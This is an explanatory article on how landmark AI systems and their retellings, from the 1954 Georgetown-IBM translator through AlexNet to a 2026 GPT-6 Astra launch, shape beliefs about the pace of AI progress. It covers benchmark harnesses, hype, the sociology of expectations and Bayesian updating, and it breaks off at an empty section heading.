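# How landmark AI systems shape expectations about AI progress

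## What is a landmark AI system?

A landmark AI system is a system, or a paper describing one, that people repeatedly cite as marking a step in the field's progress. Examples include Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. Researchers, journalists, investors and officials refer to such systems when they argue about how fast AI is advancing and what it will do next. Few systems become landmarks. By June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had 3,545 models in its database, most of them unknown outside their own specialty.

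### A definition by use

The definition above depends on how people use a result, and it draws partly on the study of citations. In 1978 Henry Small found that authors tended to cite a given highly cited chemistry paper for the same idea. He concluded that such papers serve as "standard symbols" for particular ideas, methods or data, as *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (Bornmann, Wray and Haunschild, 2019) recounts. That study also found that "paradigm" accounts for over 80% of the concept-related citations to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, although the book introduced several concepts. AI systems can become symbols in the same way. People who bring up Deep Blue usually mean only that a machine beat the best human at chess.

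Other definitions are quantitative. *Identifying landmark publications in the long run using field-normalized citation data* (Bornmann, Ye and Ye, 2018) tracked about five million papers over 25 years and identified 1,013 that stayed outstandingly cited. That method suits papers from the 1980s, but a system released last month has no citation history. Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if it has over 5,000 citations, a high training cost, over a million monthly users, the best performance on a recognised test, or equivalent historical significance, and its staff can add others at their discretion. The boundary is partly a matter of choice, since elsewhere on its site, in *AI Models*, Epoch AI sets the citation threshold at 1,000.

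A landmark need not be the first, the best or the most useful system of its kind. The list of milestones in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) opens with Deep Blue, although AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that Alan Turing published a program in 1951 that could play a full game of chess. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov doesn't establish that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that in the records of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating only in 2006. Deep Blue's usefulness was also limited, because it relied on brute-force search and hand-written rules for judging positions and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, "generalized to nothing else".

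Landmarks come in four main kinds, and outsiders can check different things about each. One is the public demonstration, in which the builders show a system working on inputs they have usually chosen. In New York on 7 January 1954, for example, IBM and Georgetown University presented a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs the event in detail.

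A method paper describes a technique that other people can adopt. The standard example is the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Much of the evidence for its importance came later, when other developers adopted the design. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced the techniques used in the ten largest publicly documented language models of the time and found that developers had adopted Google's techniques, including the Transformer, most often.

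ChatGPT became a landmark as a product. It spread partly because anyone could try it and partly because of the model's ability. The fourth kind of landmark is a scientific result that specialists can judge. The mathematician Yang-Hui He reports in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that in May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found a counterexample to a conjecture about unit distances that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Mathematicians can verify a counterexample without access to the model, but they cannot tell from it how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

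### Level, recent pace and future pace

People use a single result to support three separate claims: that AI can now do a certain thing, that recent progress was fast, and that progress will stay fast. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each requires different evidence. One sound measurement can show what AI can do now. Showing how fast AI has progressed requires at least two dated measurements on the same scale, and showing that progress is accelerating requires at least three. A claim about the future also requires some reason to think that whatever drove past progress will continue.

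Even careful publications often use the level AI has reached as evidence of how fast it is improving. A headline finding of the *2026 AI Index Report*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is that AI capability is "accelerating". Among the first evidence it gives is that several models now meet or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions, which would be just as true if progress had been slow and steady. The institute's previous survey did include evidence of recent pace, a one-year gain of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). On future pace, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats continued rapid progress to 2030 as one of several scenarios. It says this would require computing power and data to keep growing without hitting substantial limits, and developers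 to overcome present weaknesses, such as AI systems' limited ability to keep learning after training.

In the Georgetown–IBM demonstration, the claim about level was true and the other two were false. A program with 250 vocabulary items and six rules ran on a real computer and translated more than 60 Russian sentences into readable English. This was an advance because all earlier work on machine translation had been theoretical.

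Machines were not rapidly getting better at translating Russian, though an onlooker might have inferred that they were. The linguist Paul Garvin had designed many of the dictionary codes around the sentences in the sample. None of those sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The English output read well because the builders had removed most of what makes translation hard. When Georgetown began a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

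The claim about the future also proved wrong. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, forecast that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". Results over the next ten years were disappointing, and the funders set up a committee of inquiry, ALPAC. The committee then misused the landmark too, by criticizing later systems because their output needed editing when the 1954 sentences had not. Hutchins considers that comparison invalid because the 1954 program was meant as a showcase.

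Chess allows a more exact check, because programs have ratings that go back decades. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the top program's rating on the Swedish association's list between 1984 and 2018. It found none equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and the one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years. The list tracks computer chess in general rather than Deep Blue in particular, but it shows no sign of a burst of progress around 1997. The trend then continued, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the best chess engines reached a rating of 3643 in 2024.

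A forecast of AI progress can also rest on very little evidence and still come true. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy reasoned that because computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He recalls that colleagues took this as a joke because it rested on only two data points, but he now considers the estimate conservative. Two data points were poor evidence in 2020, but that was not a reason to conclude that the forecast was wrong.

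### The expectations at issue

An expectation is a belief about future AI that guides action, whether or not anyone states it. Dostert's remark is the plainest kind, a forecast with a date. The 1954 demonstration also influenced people who made no forecast. Soviet researchers who had seen reports of it chose to work on the same topic, and by early 1956 they had a prototype that followed the American design in many respects. Soviet interest seems in turn to have helped Georgetown win a grant in June 1956, officially from the National Science Foundation but with money from the Central Intelligence Agency. Hutchins thinks sponsors in the following years were more generous and less questioning than they should have been. Headlines such as "Electronic brain translates Russian" also helped change what the public believed.

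Asset prices now belong on the list too. A chip maker's share price partly reflects how much computing power investors expect future AI to need, but this estimate is hard to extract because the price also reflects their views on interest rates, competition and much else.

Researchers say they would revise their expectations in response to particular results. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants described what evidence would considerably change their minds. They mentioned coding ability most often, in eight cases. Several referred to time horizons, which the nonprofit METR measures as the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

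### Some basic vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Epoch AI, for example, runs FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. According to He, who helped write its most difficult tier, every answer in that tier must be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. This rule makes answers easy to score and lucky guesses very unlikely, but it leaves out problems whose answer is a proof.

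A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that controls the model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. Three years ago, a chatbot asked for the seventh digit of 23/145 could only guess, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Today, a chatbot passes the division to a program that can do arithmetic. The same model can therefore get quite different scores under two harnesses.

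Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Several leading developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate this, so Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware and how long it was used, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. Stanford HAI notes that when Epoch AI can do neither, it may infer compute from benchmark scores. Estimates made this way can't be used to show that more compute leads to better scores, because they are derived from the scores.

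Many results first appear in a preprint, a paper posted online before other experts have reviewed it for a journal or conference. When companies introduce a new model, they often publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. A system card is the developer's own account, even when outside testers have contributed to it.

Authors cite other publications to credit an idea, but also to strengthen an argument or please a reviewer. Bornmann and colleagues imagine one paper that 12 others mention once, in long lists of references, and a second that only eight others cite but discuss at length. A citation count ranks the first paper higher, although the second was probably more useful to its readers.

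An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, other people can download and run. This is well short of full openness, because rebuilding the model also requires the training code and data. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, 80 were released without their training code and only four had open-source training code. The most common form of release, used for 45 models, was an API, which lets people use a model online while it stays on the provider's servers.

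### Why a few laboratories produce most recent landmarks

Companies alone produced 87 of those 95 models, and academic institutions alone produced one. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Industry's lead is recent. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic teams still made most of the best-performing models around 2012. AlexNet, an image classifier from that year, came from the University of Toronto. For 2022, the paper counts 25 such models from industry teams and two from academic ones.

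Compute is the most obvious reason. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google's largest announced training run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, and those of OpenAI and Meta about a million-fold in six. They add that academic laboratories can no longer afford such runs on their own. Companies also collect large amounts of data through their ordinary business, and they have hired a growing number of the field's researchers. Money and staff seem to have helped newer laboratories make up for a late start. OpenAI, founded in 2015, matched the largest training runs of its older rivals with help from a partnership with Microsoft. Anthropic, which started in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees, had trained a model close in scale to Google's best by 2023.

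The counts somewhat exaggerate the imbalance. A model can qualify as notable under Epoch AI's criteria if it cost at least a million dollars to train or has a million monthly users, and companies are far better placed than universities to meet either threshold. A university team with a clever small model has to qualify through citations, a benchmark record or the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

### Landmark systems from 1954 to 2026

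The claims in the last column are the ones for which people commonly cite each system. Most are claims about level.

| System | Date | Maker | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM translator | January 1954 | Georgetown University and IBM | A computer can translate Russian into English |
| Deep Blue | May 1997 | IBM | A machine can beat the world chess champion |
| AlexNet | 2012 | University of Toronto | Large neural networks recognise images far better than rival methods |
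| AlphaGo | March 2016 | DeepMind | A machine can beat a top professional at Go, years earlier than many experts expected |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | A simpler network design can handle language better and train faster |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI | A much larger language model can pick up new tasks from a few examples |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | DeepMind | AI can predict many protein structures with near-experimental accuracy |
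| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI | A general-purpose chatbot can attract a mass public |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI | A language model can score well on professional and academic exams |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek | An open-weight model can rival leading American models at a low reported cost |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | A model can come close to the maximum score on very hard reasoning and mathematics benchmarks |

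## How does one result become standard evidence of rapid progress?

Each claim in the table above leaves out much of the detail of the result behind it, and this detail is usually lost in stages. Someone picks a task that outsiders understand and a human performance to compare with the system's. The maker announces the result, and experts and journalists explain what it means. Later papers and talks repeat the explanation, often without the conditions under which the system worked, so the final version can mislead even if nobody lied at any stage.

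### From a task to a standard citation

Americans in 1954, during the Cold War, needed no explanation of why a machine that could read Russian might be useful, but the public has to learn what a benchmark score means. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, gained public meaning partly because leading developers adopted it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in public documents about their models in 2025. The name probably helped too, because a high score on a test called ARC-AGI sounds like news about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people can do.

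Comparing an AI system with humans turns a score that only specialists can interpret into a statement that anyone can repeat, but such statements are easy to exaggerate. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about a system made without proper empirical or theoretical support, such as the claim that a model understands language when it has only scored well on a multiple-choice test. She also criticises DeepMind's 2017 paper on a program that taught itself Go. The paper called the program "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", even though people who knew the game's rules and aims had designed the whole system.

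A system's developer usually gives the first account of a result and has reasons to make it sound important. Thais argues that private funders dominate AI research and expect quick returns, which rewards researchers for exaggerating how fast and how original their work is. In an extreme case, she reports, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image recognition test, to get better figures for its marketing. Few landmarks come from such cheating. More often, the developer states the conditions behind a result in a footnote or a table, and other people leave them out because a well-known result can symbolize progress without them.

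### Promises that help to bring about what they promise

Announcements also affect later research. The sociology of expectations, a field that grew up in the 1990s, studies how beliefs about future technology affect its development. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise* (Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues, 2020) summarises the field's main claims. The central one is that expectations are "performative", meaning that they help to shape the future they describe. A laboratory promises a result, and a funder who believes the promise pays for the work. The money attracts staff, and other laboratories start similar projects to avoid falling behind, which makes the promised result more likely. Strongly negative expectations can instead end a line of research before anyone finds out whether it would have succeeded.

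A promise that attracts funding can also discredit the resulting work, because funders judge the results against what they were promised. Dandurand and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which in 2016 advertised a car that would drive without human input by the end of 2017. A driver-assistance system that might otherwise have impressed people looks like a failure compared with that promise. Google's suggested email replies, which Dandurand and colleagues count as a success, faced much lower expectations.

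People can act on a promise they don't believe. The paper distinguishes what a person expects from what that person thinks everyone else expects. Some aid workers thought their organisations were wasting scarce money on machine learning, but admitted that most of their colleagues expected a great deal from it. Someone in that position may still emphasise machine learning in a grant application. A landmark result can therefore redirect funding without changing many people's own expectations, as long as it changes what they think others expect.

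The consulting firm Gartner sells a popular model of what follows, the "hype cycle", in which enthusiasm rises to a peak, collapses and then recovers to a realistic level. Sociologists have criticised it as too simple. In *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, Galanos argues that hype moves from one social group to another instead of fading, drawing on 25 interviews with British AI specialists and documents from earlier booms.

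The theory is hard to test. Funders try to pick projects that will work, so a promise that attracts money and then comes true may simply have been a good forecast. To show that the promise caused the success, a researcher would need to know what would have happened without it.

### Who is most certain?

People's confidence in a result varies with their distance from the work that produced it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described one pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy knew how many assumptions it contained and were fairly uncertain about it. People who used the figures and were committed to the missile programme had fewer doubts. Doubt rose again among outsiders who distrusted the institutions or favoured another weapon, such as the bomber. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty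 trough" because the committed users sit in a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

MacKenzie's curve is a sketch with no measured scale on either axis, and it doesn't fit every field. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some climate modellers had too much confidence in their own models or played down their doubts in public. The modellers were also users, since each relied on parts that others had built.

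If the trough holds in AI, investors and product managers should be more confident in a landmark result than the researchers who tested it. Company leaders are harder to place because they are close to the work and also have a large stake in its success. Technical knowledge does not guarantee good forecasts either. Dandurand and colleagues point out that specialists tend to underestimate how hard it is to move a technology from a controlled setting into ordinary use, partly because they know little about the places where people will use it.

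In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that journalists often checked the makers' confidence rather than passing it on to the public. Their coders classified 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Benefits predominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Few articles used the language of revolution and breakthrough, and more complained that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Over half mentioned technical shortcomings, and 90% dealt mainly with the present. The term "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and articles that used it tended to criticise it.

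This is good evidence against the idea that the leading newspapers always exaggerate about AI. It is weaker evidence about how they cover landmark systems, because the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, during a lull in AI coverage that ended with ChatGPT. The number of AI articles in the three papers rose sharply in 2023.

The study's figures on sources are more relevant to launches. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers counted as having a stake when they talked about their own systems. The quotations may not have caused the difference, since a journalist who sets out to describe a useful new product is likely to call its maker anyway. But on launch day, the maker and its chosen testers are often the only people who have used the system,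 so launch stories are likely to resemble the first group of articles.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration and ALPAC

The translation program of 1954 looked up each word and followed the numeric codes attached to it. IBM's press release gave the example of "major general", which Russian writes in the opposite order. The Russian word for "general" carried the code 21 and the word for "major" carried 110. When the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Other rules chose between two English renderings by checking a neighbouring word, or dropped a word that English doesn't need. The program could handle a difficulty only if someone had foreseen it and written a code for it.

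The comparison with a human was staged for effect. The press release emphasized that the operator who punched the sentences onto cards knew no Russian. This made the computer look like the only thing in the room that knew the language, but the knowledge was in the codes that Garvin and his colleagues had written.

IBM was fairly open about the limits. Its release gave the vocabulary size and the number of rules, and quoted Léon Dostert's warning that it was not yet possible to feed in a Russian book and get out an English one. Next to the warning was his forecast of success within a few years, which is the part people remember. Reporters could easily have passed on the number of words and rules, but they would have had more trouble seeing the most important condition, which was how closely the builders had fitted the codes to the sample sentences.

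Over the next decade, US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. In 1964 the main sponsors (the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA) asked for an independent review. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, treated translation largely as a purchasing question. The committee found no shortage of human translators. It also noted that when Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, people had to edit the results, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

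The committee recommended support for computational linguistics and for tools to help human translators. American agencies largely stopped funding machine translation, and the field stayed small in the United States for more than a decade. This sequence fits the sociology of expectations well, because the promise of 1954 helped attract funding and results that fell short of that promise helped end it.

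The ALPAC report then became a landmark too, and people also simplified it. Much of its argument concerned the price and supply of human translators in the 1960s, a calculation that cheap computers later changed. But people often cite the report as a finding that machine translation could not work.

### AlexNet and the question of who was first

AlexNet became a marker of progress by beating other programs, without any comparison with people. The programs competed in a contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 the contest gave each team about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could suggest five labels for each test image, and it made an error if none was correct. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto,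 achieved 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%.

Both 2012 figures appear in the abstract of the Toronto paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and in many later accounts. The team reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, though readers could easily take it for the score of one. It had first trained two of the seven on a larger ImageNet release with about 15 million images. Five networks trained only on the contest's own data reached 16.4%, and a single one reached 18.2% on a separate set of images used for checking. The paper reports all of these details, which don't change the conclusion much because 16.4% would still have won by almost ten points.

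The dispute over precedence concerns a different omission, that of earlier work. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters and learns the filters from examples. The team trained it on two graphics processors (GPUs), video game chips that are also good at the arithmetic such networks need. AlexNet was not the first success of this combination, though people often describe it that way. Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard had trained convolutional networks on a GPU at Microsoft by 2006, about four times faster than on an ordinary processor.

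A closer predecessor of AlexNet came from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. In 2011 Dan Cireșan, working with Jürgen Schmidhuber and others there, trained deep convolutional networks on GPUs and entered them in a contest to recognise German traffic signs. The networks identified 99.46% of the signs correctly, while human testers averaged 98.84%. Schmidhuber, who calls the Swiss network DanNet, says it won four image contests before AlexNet won ImageNet. The dates support his claim, and the AlexNet paper cites the Swiss group's work.

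Several differences help explain why AlexNet still became the standard example of rapid progress. The traffic sign contest used 43 kinds of sign, which are designed to be easy to tell apart, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories, including about 120 breeds of dog. The error rate had fallen slowly over two earlier ImageNet contests, so a drop of about ten percentage points stood out, and many of the groups whose methods had lost were there to see it. Krizhevsky made his code public, which let others adapt it at once. The following year, Google bought the company that Krizhevsky and his two co-authors had founded.

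The human comparison came later, in 2014, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy labelled 1,500 ImageNet test images and got 5.1% wrong. A second person, who labelled 258 images, got 12% wrong. The 5.1% figure became known as "human-level" performance on ImageNet, though it is one well-practised person's error rate.

Thais raises a broader problem with the claim that AlexNet is used to support. Researchers widely treat ImageNet as a test of object recognition in general, but its categories come from an existing dictionary database, WordNet, and cover a rather arbitrary selection of things. The 2012 contest showed that a large neural network recognised images far better than rival methods on one list of 1,000 categories. That this would hold for images in general was a reasonable guess at the time, but the contest had not shown it.

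### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back and say when AGI had arrived, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Brockman was speaking for himself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. The company's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and nobody had measured Astra against most such work. Brockman expressed more certainty than OpenAI did in its documents, which fits Lahsen's account of confident makers better than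 MacKenzie's certainty trough.

His remark was repeated alongside a score from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that an AI agent has to learn without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how its staff tested the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

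OpenAI had described those memory features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company reported that its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost all its private reasoning after every move in the official harness and had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the model continues from a summary of what came before. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

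There is a decent case for each harness. People playing these games remember their recent thoughts, and OpenAI's commercial products let its models do the same, so the adapter arguably gives a better idea of what Astra can do in practice. ARC Prize replies that a true AGI should manage with the simple interface, and that only a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies. The choice greatly affects the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

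Astra's score became misleading when people compared it with those of older models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, says in its first paragraphs that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. A table further down puts this figure in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. A footnote to Astra's score says that OpenAI used its own harness and changed two settings, but it doesn't give Astra's Standard harness score of 62.7%. TNW, a technology news site, later admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat. On the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still very large, and it is better evidence of recent pace because only the model changed.

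The human comparison went through a similar process. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level. Astra used fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, but only with the Provider Adapter harness. The launch post quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on the 96% and on "human parity" without naming the harness. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* then correctly presented the quotation as third-party verification, but also left out the harness.

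A second human figure is harder to defend as a comparison. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* compared Astra's 99.9% with 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI had estimated the 48% from game logs in a July article about the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on a different set that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. Both human figures can be true, because people may be able to solve an environment even if the average tester solves it slowly or gives up.

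Some writers reported the full result within hours, including that the near-perfect score required a custom adapter. Buntz's (2026) headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave the lower score first. The programmer Simon Willison listed both scores and their costs on his blog.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking.

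Other independent results were mixed at first. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, initially gave Astra 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own launch table lists 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. The firm then rebuilt its index with harder tasks and more private test questions. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Weeks later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still reported that Astra's score had stayed "completely flat". Sceptics repeated the result that suited them without saying which version of the index it came from, much as the 99.9% figure had circulated without mention of the harness used to get it.

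The same article describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW reports that it relies on documented features any developer can use. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the leaderboard, cleared every level with a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia. If TNW is right, part of the 99.9% reflects how much a good harness can add to any strong model.

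OpenAI also changed the launch post after publishing it. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies. Astra's listed rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and a later version of the post gives 87.8% again. Some edits favoured Anthropic, including two higher scores on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it was correcting the figures to its best estimates.

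Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought late changes were normal, since the model, its settings and the grading often keep shifting until the last days before a launch. The change to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score can be traced fairly well. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's adapter score at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the run at the lower "high" setting. OpenAI says in its post that it reports the best score at any effort, so it seems to have applied its stated rule. But under that rule, chance variation between runs can only raise the headline number.

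### What the retellings left out

| Case | What people repeat | Condition often left out | The claim with the condition restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM, 1954 | A computer translated Russian | The builders had fitted the codes to the sample sentences | A computer translated a prepared sample |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% error against 26.2% | The team averaged seven networks and used extra training data for two | 16.4% against 26.2% |
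| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 99.9% against 7.8% | The two models ran in different harnesses | 62.7% against 7.8% |

Omitting a condition matters to the extent that restoring it changes the claim. AlexNet's claim barely changes. Astra's becomes more modest but is still impressive, though it no longer supports the suggestion that the test has nothing left to measure under common conditions. The Georgetown claim becomes much weaker evidence of progress.

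AlexNet's developers published the crucial condition behind its result, and ARC Prize published the one for Astra on launch day, so most of the omissions came in later accounts. The 1954 audience was worse off because, although it could learn how small the translation program's vocabulary was, it had no practical way to try the program on a new sentence. Outsiders can now test a product like Astra within days, which is why the first corrections appeared in its launch week, while ALPAC's verdict took twelve years.

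In two of the cases, a pair of numbers persuaded readers. Readers may ask what to compare a single score with, but a second score seems to provide the comparison, and they rarely check whether both scores come from the same test.

These steps alone don't make a result a landmark. More than a year before AlexNet, the Swiss traffic sign network won a public contest on a task anyone could understand and scored above the human average, but few people outside the field cite it.

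## How much should one result change an estimate of the pace?

Even when a claim such as Astra's rise from 7.8% to 62.7% has its conditions restored, a reader still has to work out how far to revise an estimate of the pace of AI. Under Bayes' rule, from probability theory, the revision depends not on how impressive the result is but on how much more likely it would be if progress were fast than if progress were slow.

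### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probabilities of two rival views. Someone who thinks fast and slow progress equally likely holds odds of 1 to 1, and someone who gives fast progress a 20% chance holds odds of 1 to 4. When a result arrives, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if progress is fast ÷ probability of the result if progress is slow)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose a result had an 80% chance of arriving by now if progress is fast and a 50% chance if progress is slow. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. Someone who started at even odds would now have odds of 1.6 to 1, so their belief in fast progress would rise from 50% to about 62%. Someone who started at 20% would rise to about 29%.

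These changes are modest because the result was fairly likely either way. If it had only a 10% chance under slow progress, the ratio would be 8, and the person who began at even odds would end at 89%. Arguments over a landmark are therefore mostly about how likely the same result would have been under slow progress.

The rule also applies when a result does not arrive. If the result in the example had not arrived, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and belief in fast progress would have fallen from 50% to 29%. Anyone who plans to raise their estimate when a result arrives has to lower it when the result is late. This is easy to forget because newspapers rarely report that a result is late.

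Results add up only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Two independent results with a ratio of 1.6 each would move the person at even odds to 72%. The second adds less if both came from the same cause, such as cheaper graphics chips. Another article about the first result adds nothing.

### When surprises are likely somewhere

The percentages above apply to a result that someone chose in advance to watch for. Most people hear about a result because it was surprising, which creates a selection effect. Suppose progress is slow, and each of 20 tasks has only a 5% chance of an early surprise in some period. The chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Someone who reads only about surprises will therefore probably read about one even if progress is slow.

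Now suppose fast progress would double each task's chance to 10%. The right conclusion for someone who starts at even odds depends on what they know about the other tasks.

| What the person knows | Likelihood ratio | Belief in fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| The one task they chose in advance produced a surprise | 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2.0 | 67% |
| At least one of the 20 tasks did | 0.88 ÷ 0.64 = 1.4 | 58% |
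| Exactly one of the 20 tasks did | 0.27 ÷ 0.38 = 0.7 | 42% |

With full information, a single surprise is mild evidence that progress is slow, because fast progress should have produced about two surprises. The news story would be the same in all three cases.

The calculation treats the tasks as independent, but real tasks are not. A better training method can speed up work on many tasks at once, so surprises tend to cluster. This makes the chance of seeing at least one surprise if progress is slow somewhat lower than 64%, but it doesn't change the direction of the correction.

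To make the correction, someone would have to record failures and delays as well as successes. They would list each task and its forecast date before anyone knew the result, and keep tasks that missed their date on the list. The list would then include Léon Dostert's forecast for machine translation and Tesla's promised driverless car alongside the successes.

The record should also cover work inside laboratories, though outsiders seldom know how many versions of a system a laboratory tries and discards before it publishes one. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on whether AI might advance very suddenly, raises this question.

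### How AlphaGo played Go

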